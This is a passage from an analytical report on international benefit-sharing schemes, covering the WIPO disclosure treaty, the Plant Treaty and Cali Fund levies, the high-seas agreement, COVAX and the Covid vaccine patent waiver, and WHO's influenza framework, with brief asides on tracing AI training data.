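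Ratification may speed up, since 44 states had signed the treaty by March 2026, according to WIPO (2026), and officials from several regions say they are preparing to join. The signatories include Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia, but not the United States, China, Japan or India. *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, published in July, proposes a group of "Friends" to promote ratification and help governments write compatible laws.

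The United States opposes the treaty. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) reports that in July the United States also led resistance to changing the Patent Cooperation Treaty, through which inventors file in many countries at once, to let applicants make the disclosure in those filings. According to Mondaq's *WIPO member states approve new treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge*, opponents consider the disclosure requirement a burden on inventors and think the Nagoya Protocol and ordinary patent rules already cover it.

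### Whether disclosure brings in money

Supporters argue that a community cannot ask for a share of an invention it has never heard of. The San's experience supports this, but it also suggests that publishing a patent is not enough. The South African council's international patents date from 1998, three years before the San found out about them. Patents that named the San would have been easier to find, but only if someone had been looking.

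Some countries had their own disclosure rules long before the treaty. According to Swisscam's *Doing Business in Brazil*, Brazil's 2015 law requires a company to register its use of Brazilian genetic resources before it applies for a patent, publishes its results or sells a product, and penalises late registration. But Brazil has reported only small benefits. Since 2000, Colombia and its Andean neighbours have gone further by requiring applicants to submit the access contract itself, and they can annul a patent granted without it. Colombia still attracted almost no commercial contracts.

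India, which also requires applicants to disclose origin, has reported far more money than any other country. But Indian law separately requires many users to get approval and pay a share, so the disclosure rule probably accounts for little of that money.

These results are discouraging, but they are not a fair test of an international rule. Colombia can check only patents filed in Colombia, while drug companies care most about their patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. If those places required disclosure, Colombia would learn about uses that its own law can't reach. This is the best argument for the treaty, and the reason American opposition matters more than the slow pace of ratification.

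Even in those markets, the treaty would give Colombia only information, and Colombia would need some other law or contract to obtain the money. The information could still be worth having, because disclosure takes an honest applicant very little effort. But disclosure would not produce income by itself, as the hoodia case shows. After 2003 nobody disputed that the knowledge was the San's, and they still received only $73,000.

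### Tracing what goes into an AI model

At a meeting during WIPO's talks in September 2026, the law professor Margo Bagley said that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs from traditional medicine but make it harder to trace what the holders of that knowledge had contributed (WHO, 2026). If a model trained on thousands of texts about medicinal plants identifies a useful compound, the company may have no record of which text mattered. It could then truthfully declare the source unknown, which the WIPO treaty would allow.

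People who want a share of the income from the model itself would struggle to show that it was "based on" their work. A novelist might be able to prove that her book was in the training data, but the model would work almost as well without it, so the book was not necessary. The same is true of nearly every other text, even though developers needed texts to build the model. A hospital whose scans made up most of the training data for a diagnostic model would have a much stronger case. AI developers also tend to keep their methods and data secret instead of patenting them, so a rule that applied only to patent applications would miss most of what they use.

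For writing on the open web, a charge like the rooibos levy looks more practical. Writers would not have to show which sentence had improved which model, just as the San and Khoi did not have to show which tea company had used which piece of knowledge. Writers would still have to agree on who should receive the money, which would be harder for everyone who has ever posted online than it was for two peoples with councils to represent them.

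## Replacing contracts with a pooled levy: crop seeds, gene sequence data and the high seas

A pooled levy charges a whole class of users at a standard rate, as the rooibos levy does, and puts the money into one fund. States have tried versions of this for crop seeds, gene sequences and organisms from the high seas. These levies are much simpler than Nagoya contracts, but companies have paid very little into the first two funds, and the high-seas fund will start with money from governments.

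### Why sequence data broke the contract model

A Nagoya contract works only if the user needs something the provider can withhold, such as a root or a soil sample. Digital sequence information (DSI), an organism's genetic code stored as data, removes that need. Once a laboratory sequences a microbe from a Kenyan hot spring and posts the result in a public database, a company anywhere can download the sequence for free and order a synthetic copy of a gene from it. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* points out that there are rules for companies that travel to collect material, but few for the databases.

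Suppose a company wants a detergent enzyme that works in cold water. It downloads 5,000 versions of a gene from organisms in 40 countries, uses software to find what the cold-tolerant versions have in common, and designs a version not found in nature. Under separate contracts, the company would have to negotiate with 40 governments, each with a claim to a small part of the result. If it paid $100,000 a year, divided equally among the sequences, the payment for each would be $20, far less than the cost of writing a contract.

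Many database records also don't give the country of origin. Governments could have restricted access to the databases until users agreed to pay, but scientists everywhere, including in the countries that want the money, rely on open data. In December 2022 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided to set up a common mechanism instead.

### The Plant Treaty's common pool

Crop breeders had a similar problem long before sequencing was cheap. A modern wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from many countries, so dividing a royalty among them would be impractical. The 2001 Plant Treaty therefore created a multilateral system, a shared pool of seeds and other breeding material from 64 food and forage crops. Breeders can order samples from participating gene banks under one standard contract, which members adopted in 2006. Any payment goes into the treaty's Benefit-sharing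 Fund rather than to the country a sample came from.

A company must pay if it sells a variety bred from the pool and prevents others from using that variety for research and breeding, typically with a patent. It owes 1.1 percent of sales after a 30 percent deduction, or 0.77 percent of total sales. A company with $10 million in annual sales of a patented wheat would owe $77,000 a year. If other breeders can use the variety freely, payment is voluntary.

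A company can also choose to pay 0.5 percent of its sales of all varieties of the crop, restricted or not. This option is cheaper only if restricted varieties bred from the pool make up more than about 65 percent of those sales (0.5 ÷ 0.77), so it would benefit few companies.

The trigger excludes most of the industry. Breeders' rights under the UPOV convention let competitors use a protected variety for further breeding, so a company that relies on those rights instead of a patent owes nothing. Companies can also avoid payment by breeding from their own collections or from material they acquired before the treaty. Developing a variety often takes ten years or more, so even a breeder that owes money starts paying late.

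The pool itself has been a success. Gene banks have sent out more than six million samples under the standard contract, most of them from international research centres. But no company made a substantial payment until 2018, when the Dutch vegetable seed company Nunhems paid $119,083. At a rate of 0.77 percent, that corresponds to about $15 million in sales, whereas companies worldwide sell roughly $50 billion of seed a year.

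Governments have supplied most of the fund's money. Each year Norway gives the equivalent of 0.1 percent of the value of seed sold there, and Italy, Spain, Germany and the European Union have also contributed. In 2009 the treaty's members set a target of $116 million over five years but raised only a fraction of it. Applying Norway's formula to seed sales worldwide would raise about $50 million a year, without anyone having to trace individual varieties.

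The main reform proposal is similar. Companies would subscribe to the system and pay a percentage of their seed sales, whether or not a particular variety came from the pool. The package would also cover more crops. Members met in Lima in November 2025 to conclude more than a decade of talks but could not agree, so the old payment rules still apply.

### What a company would owe the Cali Fund

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), the decision that set the terms of the Cali Fund for sequence data, applies to companies in sectors that benefit from such data "directly or indirectly", rather than using the Plant Treaty's payment trigger. It lists drugs, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information services related to sequence data, including AI. Public databases, universities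 and public research institutes do not have to pay, and neither do companies in these sectors that do not use sequence data.

A company counts as large enough to contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. It should then pay 1 percent of its profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue.

A cosmetics company with $300 million in assets, $400 million in sales and $60 million in profit exceeds all three thresholds and would owe $600,000 on its profit or $400,000 on its revenue. The decision doesn't say that the higher figure applies, so the company would presumably pay $400,000. The two methods give the same result when profit is 10 percent of revenue. Revenue is the cheaper basis for companies with higher margins, including many drug companies, while those with lower margins would pay less on profit.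 A company that makes a loss could choose profit and pay nothing.

The thresholds also exempt some well-funded companies. A biotechnology start-up with $500 million from investors but no sales or profit exceeds only one of them. Exempting it is reasonable if the aim is to share gains, since it hasn't made any yet, but another company may buy it before it owes a payment.

A company that pays gets a certificate for the year, which exempts it from further monetary claims within the mechanism's scope, and it can use as many sequences as it likes. But the decision leaves national benefit-sharing laws intact and only invites governments to align them with the fund. A company could therefore pay $400,000 and still receive a demand from a country whose own law covers sequence data.

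### What the fund has received

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026), which cites Agence France-Presse. A single company just over the sales and profit thresholds would owe about $50,000, whether calculated on sales or profit, which is about seven times the fund's total receipts.

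The first payment was $1,000 and came from an AI start-up called TierraViva AI. No large AI developer is known to have paid.

The rates can't explain this. Countries' reported income from Nagoya contracts averages $6.2 million a year, which equals 0.1 percent of $6.2 billion in sales, and one fairly large drug company sells more than that. The obvious explanation is that nobody has to pay. The decision uses "should" throughout its provisions on contributions, and it only invites governments to take measures that would "incentivize" companies in their jurisdiction to contribute. Within three weeks of the conference that adopted the decision, Ramakrishnan (2024) asked in *COP16* whether any money would come in.

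### The Yerevan conference

Governments had planned to fix the thresholds and rates at their next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, and to adopt a formula for dividing the money. They still disagreed about a lot in the conference's final days. In *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11*, a letter inviting ministers to talks on 28 October, the COP17 Presidency asked whether the fund should begin operating at once or wait for better rules, and whether companies should pay on all their revenue or be allowed to count only products that use sequence data.

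This last question matters a great deal to the cosmetics company. If only such products are charged and they make up a tenth of its sales, its payment falls from $400,000 to $40,000. Charging only those products sounds fairer, but the fund would have to investigate each product to decide whether it counts, which is the work a levy is supposed to avoid. A shampoo might contain an enzyme that the company designed from sequences, or the company might have used sequence data only to test the shampoo's safety.

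Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts at Yerevan, and describes the fund as "nearly empty". The president's draft decision on sequence data, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, postponed most of the difficult choices. It reaffirmed the indicative rates without making them compulsory, and sent the study on rates and company sizes to another body. A new working group would consider product-based payments and report to the next conference, in Quito in 2028. Meanwhile, the fund could issue certificates on a trial basis, but only to companies that pay at the indicative rates.

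The draft would also let the fund pay out money before Quito if it reaches $150 million. At the pace of its first twenty months, that would take about 35,000 years. But if companies contributed 0.1 percent of revenue, $150 billion in sales would be enough, which is about what two or three of the largest drug companies sell in a year.

### Who would get the money

At least half the fund should support indigenous peoples and local communities, where national circumstances and law allow. They could receive the money through their government or directly, through institutions they choose. Direct payment would stop governments from keeping the money, but governments could cite national law to object to it.

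Under the Yerevan draft, an early payout of $150 million would be divided like this:

| Recipients | Basis for dividing it among countries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and transition countries | Equal shares | $15 million |
| The same countries | Income per person, with more for poorer countries | $7.5 million |
| The same countries | An index of each country's importance for biodiversity | $52.5 million |
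| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | The same three measures | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Not specified | $7.5 million |

Niger would get money from this fund even if no company had ever used a Nigerien gene, which would be impossible under an ABS contract. Madagascar, with its many unique species, would get far more, because 70 percent of the countries' half is allocated by biodiversity. This makes sense for a fund meant to pay for conservation, but pooling money doesn't by itself direct it to the poorest, since governments still have to choose the formula.

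The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the pooled mechanism must not become a way to digitise and sell the South's genetic resources without consent. Under a contract system, a community that objects to a company using its plant's genes can refuse to sign, but a levy gives it no such choice. Communities had already lost most of that power over public sequences, so the objection applies more strongly to putting new sequences online than to charging for those already public.

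### High-seas organisms: governments pay first

The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, which entered into force in January 2026, covers genetic material from waters and seabed that belong to no state. No country can claim to be the provider, so bilateral contracts were not possible.

A research team notifies a public clearing-house through its government instead of asking permission. The notice is normally due at least six months before the expedition and describes where the team will go, what it will collect and who is funding it. The clearing-house gives the project an identifier that stays with the samples and sequences. Within a year of collecting, the team must report where it has deposited the samples and sequences. Later notices cover publications, patents, products and, where the information is available, sales. Databases must also report every two years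 on overall access to this material, which is much easier than tracking every download.

The agreement requires each developed member state to pay a yearly amount into a special fund, even before anyone has developed a product. The payment equals half the state's contribution to the agreement's own budget. If that budget were $10 million and France's part were $500,000, France would pay the special fund another $250,000. If developed countries together covered 70 percent of the budget, the fund would receive $3.5 million a year. Nobody can calculate the real amounts until the members' first conference, which must meet by mid-January 2027, adopts a budget.

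These payments continue until members agree on a permanent system, which could include milestone payments, a percentage of sales, or a fee based on how much a country uses the material. If members can't reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can decide, although any member may delay applying the decision to itself for up to four years. The interim payments are small, but they give developed countries a reason to finish the negotiations, because a charge on companies could reduce what their governments pay. Delay on the seabed costs rich countries nothing, since they owe nothing until mining begins.

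| | Crop seeds | Gene sequences | High-seas organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that restrict others' use of a variety bred from the pool | Large companies in sectors that use sequence data | Developed member states, for now |
| Rate | 0.77% of the variety's sales, or 0.5% of all sales of the crop | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Half of each state's contribution to the budget |
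| Is payment compulsory? | Yes, under the contract | No, unless national law requires it | Yes |
| Company money so far | Few payments | $7,085 by October 2026 | None: members have not set a charge |

### Should the levy be compulsory?

The best argument for a compulsory levy is that a voluntary one puts the companies that pay it at a disadvantage. If the cosmetics company contributes $400,000 and its competitors contribute nothing, it has higher costs and the same access to the databases. Its directors would struggle to justify that to shareholders, even if they thought the fund was a good idea. A law that charged every competitor 0.1 percent of revenue, or 10 cents on every $100 of sales, would remove this disadvantage.

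Governments are also tempted to leave the payment to others. If Germany required its companies to contribute, almost all the money would go to other countries, while companies in a state with no such law would pay nothing. The United States has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, although it has many of the world's leading biotechnology companies and runs one of the largest sequence databases. Members could instead charge the levy on sales in their own markets, so an American drug company would owe the same levy on its German sales as a German competitor.

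Opponents can reasonably object that a compulsory charge on total revenue is a tax, that it would fall on products with little connection to sequence data, and that companies could end up paying twice. Before making the levy compulsory, governments would need to agree that a certificate settles claims under national laws, and that a seed company doesn't pay both the Plant Treaty and the Cali Fund for the same use. Otherwise the levy would add to the cost of contracts instead of replacing them. Companies might also pass the charge on to patients, though a 0.1 percent increase in drug prices would be hard to notice.

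The dispute over indirect use is harder to settle. If the fund had to prove that a company used sequence data, the company could avoid paying by keeping its methods secret. Requiring companies to prove that they didn't use the data would make nearly every firm in the listed sectors pay, including a few that shouldn't. The same problem would arise for a charge on AI companies that trained on public data. Wrongly charging a non-user does fairly little harm when the levy is small and broad, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company and keep the rate low.

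## Delivering a scarce technology: COVAX and the waiver of vaccine patents

Covid-19 vaccines are the closest precedent for sharing a new technology that a few companies and states control. Governments tried two ways of getting them to poorer countries. COVAX, an international purchasing scheme, bought doses and divided them among its members. India and South Africa also asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights so that more factories could make vaccines. COVAX delivered almost 2 billion doses, but very few arrived in the first half of 2021, when vaccines were scarcest. The WTO agreed to a much narrower measure in June 2022, and no country is known to have used it.

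### How COVAX was meant to work

WHO, Gavi and CEPI (which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases) launched COVAX in April 2020, and 193 participants joined. Richer participants paid for their own doses, while donors paid for those of 92 poorer economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. Gavi pooled the money and negotiated advance purchase agreements, promising to buy a certain number of doses if a vaccine was approved.

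Gavi hoped that buying for so many countries at once would bring low prices and encourage manufacturers to build more capacity. It also planned to order from many companies, since nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work. This gave rich countries a reason to join, because a government that had ordered a vaccine that failed could still get another one through COVAX. But the richest governments could afford to order several vaccines themselves, and they could still do so after joining COVAX.

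COVAX planned to divide doses among countries by population. Each country would get enough for 20 percent of its people before any country got more, so Niger, with about 25 million people, could expect enough for 5 million. At first the rule ignored doses that countries had bought elsewhere. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation for Gavi, found that this made global access less equal than it could have been, because a country with large orders of its own got the same share as one with none. COVAX gave more priority to countries with low coverage only after September 2021.

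### Why the doses came late

COVAX's first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating. Poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. Deliveries then fell far behind the plan.

| Date | Planned doses | Delivered doses |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2021 | – | 38 million, to 100 countries |
| End of 2021, the 92 poorer economies | 950 million | 833 million |
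| End of 2021, all members | 2 billion | Just under 1 billion |
| End of 2023, all members | – | 1.98 billion |

COVAX missed the target for the 92 economies by only 12 percent, but most of their doses arrived in the last months of the year.

The main cause was that rich countries had ordered first. By August 2020 the US government had funded at least six vaccine developers in return for rights to 800 million doses, and Britain had ordered more than five doses per person. At that point COVAX had an agreement with one company, the Serum Institute of India. It ended 2020 with binding agreements for 370 million doses, less than a fifth of what it planned to deliver the following year.

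A shortage of cash may also have slowed COVAX. Fundraising for the 92 economies began only in July 2020, and Gavi's rules didn't let it sign a binding order without money to back it. An article on Bizcommunity argues that this limited COVAX's early contracts. Cooper and colleagues heard conflicting accounts. Some senior staff told them that a lack of cash had never held up a finished deal, and COVAX didn't sign with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson until months after it had substantial funds. More money in mid-2020 might have bought an earlier place in the queue, but rich governments could have responded by offering more.

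COVAX's low prices were one of its successes, but they may also have delayed its supply. It paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, compared with an average of $20.85 in high-income countries. Its first agreement with Pfizer, in January 2021, covered only 40 million doses, and at those prices Pfizer could earn about $560 million more by selling them to rich countries. Many people told the evaluators that manufacturers had put COVAX behind richer customers. No company has admitted this, and some sources blamed the small Pfizer order on COVAX's own worries about ultra-cold storage. COVAX could do little about delays, whatever their cause, because most of its contracts had no enforceable delivery dates.

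COVAX relied most heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence for $3 a dose. Gavi had paid the company $300 million in advance, with Gates Foundation financing, to expand production for poorer countries. COVAX expected 64 percent of its doses in the first five months of 2021 to come from the institute. In April, during a deadly wave of infections, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. The new capacity was then used for India, where health workers gave more than 1.5 billion doses of the institute's vaccines.

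The export halt badly harmed COVAX's African members, but it also saved lives in India, which was one of the 92 economies. Relying on the Serum Institute had been reasonable, since COVAX may have had no other supplier that could provide so much so soon. Many observers also blamed the United States for holding back exports of materials that vaccine factories elsewhere needed.

Donations filled much of the gap and made up about half of COVAX's deliveries in 2021. Rich countries had ordered several vaccines in case some failed, but most of them worked, which left those countries with more doses than they needed. COVAX's designers hadn't planned for this. Each donation required an agreement among Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer, covering matters such as liability if the vaccine harmed someone. Some doses were so close to expiry that countries refused them or couldn't use them in time. A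 US deal with Pfizer worked better because Pfizer would make the doses for COVAX, which could plan around them. The deal was for 500 million doses, a number the US later doubled, with COVAX paying for some of them.

By 2022 COVAX had too much vaccine. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) reports that COVAX negotiated its firm orders down from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion, and that donors had to decide what to do with $2.49 billion. Money for transporting and giving the vaccines had come late. Gavi approved $775 million for this in June 2021, but countries had received little of it by the end of the year.

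### What the delay cost in lives

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many people each group of countries had vaccinated by 8 December 2021 and how many deaths this prevented. The table combines these results with Cooper and colleagues' figures for how much each group depended on COVAX.

| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated | Deaths averted per 10,000 people | Share of 2021 doses from COVAX |
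|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 66 | 1% |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 37 | 37% if donor-funded, 2% if self-financing |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 22 | 38%, excluding India |
| Low | 4% | 3 | 79% |

Low-income countries never caught up. RTI International reports that only 36 percent of their people had received at least one dose by the end of 2023. By then supply was plentiful, but demand had faded and many health systems had struggled to deliver the vaccines.

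Watson and colleagues modelled the spread of Covid in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, with and without vaccines. When they fitted the model to official Covid deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. When they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, they estimated 19.8 million. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because many poor countries record few of their deaths, but it relies on estimates where there are no records. Both figures assume that infections would have spread at the same underlying rate without vaccines, so they may overstate the benefit in countries that relaxed restrictions because people were vaccinated.

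To estimate the effect of fairer supply, the same team scaled up each country's actual vaccinations across the year to reach a target. If the donor-funded countries had all fully vaccinated 20 percent of eligible people, which was COVAX's goal, about 157,000 more people would have survived. If every country had reached WHO's goal of 40 percent, the number would have been about 599,000. This method keeps each country's actual start date for vaccination.

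The timing of vaccination affected how many people died. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* used an age-based epidemic model of 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. In the model, these countries could have avoided between 54 and 94 percent of their COVID-19 deaths in the period studied if they had matched the daily vaccination rates of selected rich countries. Starting as early as the rich countries, with no extra doses, would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent.

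Two other estimates also exceed Watson and colleagues' figures. RTI International cites a model by Moore and colleagues in which full sharing of vaccines prevents 1.3 million deaths worldwide by the end of 2021. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* found, using a linear model, that 40 percent coverage in all 92 economies would have averted 120 percent more excess deaths. Watson and colleagues' results imply a gain of only about 7 percent in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Their model is the better guide to the 40 percent scenario because it simulates transmission between people, which a linear model can't do.

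COVAX still saved many lives. Imperial College London, in modelling that Gavi commissioned, estimated that its doses prevented 857,000 deaths in the 92 economies by the end of 2021 and 2.7 million by the end of 2022. Some of those countries might have obtained doses elsewhere without COVAX, so its net effect could be smaller.

### The waiver that India and South Africa requested

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to protect patents, trade secrets and similar rights. It already lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows a company to use a patent without the owner's consent in return for payment. But a factory with such a licence must normally sell mainly in its own country, so the licences do little for countries without factories.

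India and South Africa asked for much more in October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination. *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis* describes how their proposal was narrowed.

| | October 2020 request | May 2021 revision | June 2022 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything to prevent or treat Covid | Vaccines, tests, treatments and related products | Vaccines |
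| Rules suspended | Protection of patents, trade secrets, copyright and industrial designs | The same | The limit on exports under a compulsory licence |
| Duration | Until the world had immunity | At least three years | Five years |

The United States, Switzerland and Britain opposed the first version of the waiver proposal. In May 2021 the US government announced that it supported a waiver in principle, according to Mondaq's *WTO Adopts Compromise on the Waiver of Patent Rights*. *From Necessity to Flexibility* lists the African Group and the group of least developed countries among the sponsors of the revised proposal later that month. The European Union wanted to make compulsory licensing easier instead, and its approach became the core of the final text. The EU, the US, India and South Africa worked out the compromise in small-group talks, and a draft leaked in March 2022, according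 to IISD's *TRIPS Waiver Negotiations Go Down to the Wire*.

Under the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), any developing country can license a factory to make Covid vaccines without first negotiating with the patent owner, and can export any amount of the output to other developing countries. *The WTO TRIPS Decision on COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) points out that the decision waives only the export limit. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* concludes that the other provisions may speed up licensing but give governments little new legal power. KEI, which campaigns for access to medicines, calls the result "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver" in *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022).

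The decision also encouraged developing countries that could already make Covid vaccines, the ones best placed to export them, to promise not to use the waiver.

A government that uses the decision has to notify the WTO, and none is known to have done so. The option expires in June 2027 unless members extend it. IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022) reports an estimate by KEI's James Love that a new vaccine made this way could take two to three years to reach the market, even under optimistic assumptions. By June 2022 COVAX already had more doses than countries wanted, which left few manufacturers with a reason to try.

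Tests and treatments were still useful at that point, and members had promised to decide within six months whether to include them. KEI's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP* reports that the talks took 18 months and produced no extension. Even a permanent right to export may not be enough. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) urges the WTO to investigate why countries don't use an older system for exporting medicines made under compulsory licences.

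### Patents or know-how

South Centre (2022), an organisation of developing countries, argued that intellectual property had kept manufacturers from expanding supply. It said companies refused to share their technology even though governments had paid for much of the development. Addor (2023) replied in *How (Not) to Sleepwalk into the Next Pandemic!* that hundreds of development and manufacturing partnerships had formed quickly. Balfour (2022) reported in *WTO waives intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines* that the drug industry's international federation considered trade barriers the biggest obstacle. Neither Addor nor the federation is neutral, since Addor is a senior official at the Swiss patent office and the federation represents patent owners. However, India's export halt supports the federation's point.

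In a more independent assessment, Cooper and colleagues concluded that waiving patents would not generally be enough without detailed instructions and help from the original developer. A chemist can often copy a pill from published information, but a vaccine manufacturer usually needs this support. Suspending legal protection for trade secrets, as the 2020 request proposed, would not have forced companies to reveal them. Almost every firm able to make a range of new vaccines to international standards was already making Covid vaccines.

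Production could start quickly when the developer cooperated. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute in June 2020, and COVAX was delivering doses within India by January 2021. Brazil also signed agreements with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac in June 2020. Brazilian factories first filled vials with imported vaccine, then learned to make AstraZeneca's active ingredient, with about $350 million of government investment. By the end of 2021, these two agreements had supplied 55 percent of Brazil's doses, and COVAX only 3 percent.

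On this evidence, companies' control of know-how and the shortage of factories were probably bigger obstacles in 2021 than patents alone. South Centre was therefore right about the refusal to share, even if a patent waiver would not have solved the problem.

Campaigners wanted COVAX to make technology sharing a condition of its purchases, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that it had enough leverage to do so. Oxford University had more leverage, because it owned the original rights to AstraZeneca's vaccine and could require the company to supply poorer countries. CEPI attached access conditions to some of its research grants. Public funders can ask for such terms while a company still needs their money. By the time COVAX was buying, the leading manufacturers had more orders from rich countries than they could fill.

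### The mRNA programme in South Africa

WHO tried to spread the missing know-how without the original developers' help. In 2021 it chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other developing countries to make it. mRNA vaccines, which include Pfizer's and Moderna's, give the body genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. *Policy responses to COVID-19* describes the work as reverse engineering, starting from Moderna's recipe. By early 2022 Afrigen had made a laboratory batch without Moderna's help.

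That was fast for a small company, and it suggests that a capable team can recover much of what a developer keeps secret. But a laboratory batch still has to go through trials, approval and large-scale production. This one came after the worst of the shortage, so the programme added nothing to supply in 2021. Its main value is for later vaccines, because the partner factories can apply the same methods to other diseases. They will need regular orders between pandemics to keep their staff and equipment.

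An AI model is easier to hand over than a vaccine, since anyone with enough chips can run published weights without the developer's help. But training the next model takes know-how and engineers, much as making the next vaccine does.

### Signs that a pooled buyer is being outbid

COVAX's trouble was visible before India halted exports. Four of the warning signs below had appeared by January 2021.

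| Warning sign | What happened at COVAX |
|---|---|
| Richer buyers sign first | The US had rights to 800 million doses when COVAX had one agreement |
| Talks don't turn into contracts | In December 2020 COVAX was discussing up to 2 billion doses for 2021, but it ended the month with 370 million under contract |
| A leading supplier offers very little | Pfizer's first agreement covered 40 million doses |
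| One supplier carries the plan | The Serum Institute was to provide 64 percent of early doses |
| Members start buying elsewhere | Slow deliveries in 2021 sent many countries to other sellers, which weakened COVAX's bargaining power |

The gap between talks and contracts is probably the most useful of these, because a buyer can measure it every month without knowing what its rivals are doing. A fund that bought computing time for poorer states could track the same gap, since it too would compete with richer customers for limited capacity.

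Cooper and colleagues recommend that a future scheme concentrate on the countries least able to buy vaccines themselves and require suppliers to disclose their delivery queues. COVAX could not demand that in 2020, so governments would have to settle such terms before the next shortage. They are already trying to agree on vaccine access in advance, through the unfinished annex to the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

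## Agreeing the exchange before an emergency: influenza viruses and the pandemic agreement

COVAX had to buy vaccines after rich governments had already ordered them. For influenza, WHO signs contracts years before a pandemic. Companies that receive flu viruses from its laboratories promise it benefits in return, which can include part of the vaccine they make in the next pandemic. In 2025 WHO's members agreed to do something similar for other dangerous pathogens, but they are still negotiating the terms.

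### Indonesia's refusal in 2007

In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's network of influenza laboratories, which needed them to follow changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. More people had died of H5N1 in Indonesia than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesia would have to buy. She claimed sovereignty over the virus, much as countries had claimed sovereignty over their plants, and opened talks with the American company Baxter about vaccine supplies.

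Critics accused Indonesia of endangering everyone, including its own people. But other governments wanted Indonesia to share samples again, and WHO members began negotiating new rules that year. The talks took four years. In 2009, a different flu virus caused a pandemic and rich countries ordered most of the vaccine, which made Supari's complaint harder to dismiss. In May 2011, WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

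### The two influenza contracts

The framework uses two standard contracts. The first covers laboratories inside WHO's network, which pass viruses to one another and agree not to seek patents on them. The second covers companies and institutes outside the network that receive a virus from it. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that a public website records each shipment and that a notice sent with the virus states that recipients have to sign.

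WHO's *SMTA 2* requires a vaccine or antiviral manufacturer to choose at least two commitments from a list. One is to donate at least 10 percent of its "real time" pandemic vaccine production to WHO. Others include reserving vaccine for WHO at an affordable price and licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that make test kits can offer kits or training. Universities and research institutes do not have to offer anything, but 29 of the 76 that had signed did, usually training.

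"Real time" production is the most valuable part of the bargain. A manufacturer that makes 10 million doses a week and has promised 10 percent would hand over a million every week from the start, even if richer customers had ordered earlier.

By 2026 WHO had signed more than 100 of these contracts. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that these contracts and the framework's other agreements have secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 test kits. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would get about 440 million. That would be enough to give two doses to 220 million people, roughly a third of the population of low-income countries.

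### The annual payment

Companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests and use the laboratory network also pay in cash, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets their yearly total at half the network's running costs. They had contributed $350 million by 2026, an average of about $23 million a year since 2011. That is more than six times what governments have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol for all the world's plants, animals and microbes.

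The companies' need for the network probably explains much of the difference. Flu viruses change constantly, and vaccine makers rely on the network's laboratories to choose and prepare strains for each season's vaccine. A manufacturer that refused to pay would damage a relationship it needs again the following year, whereas a drug company may never need Costa Rica again once it has finished testing a plant extract from there.

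WHO has used the money to support 86 countries with laboratories, disease surveillance, drug regulation and pandemic planning. An equal split of the whole amount would have given each country about $4 million over fifteen years. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, accepts that the funds are limited and describes them as a supplement to other money.

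### What no pandemic has tested

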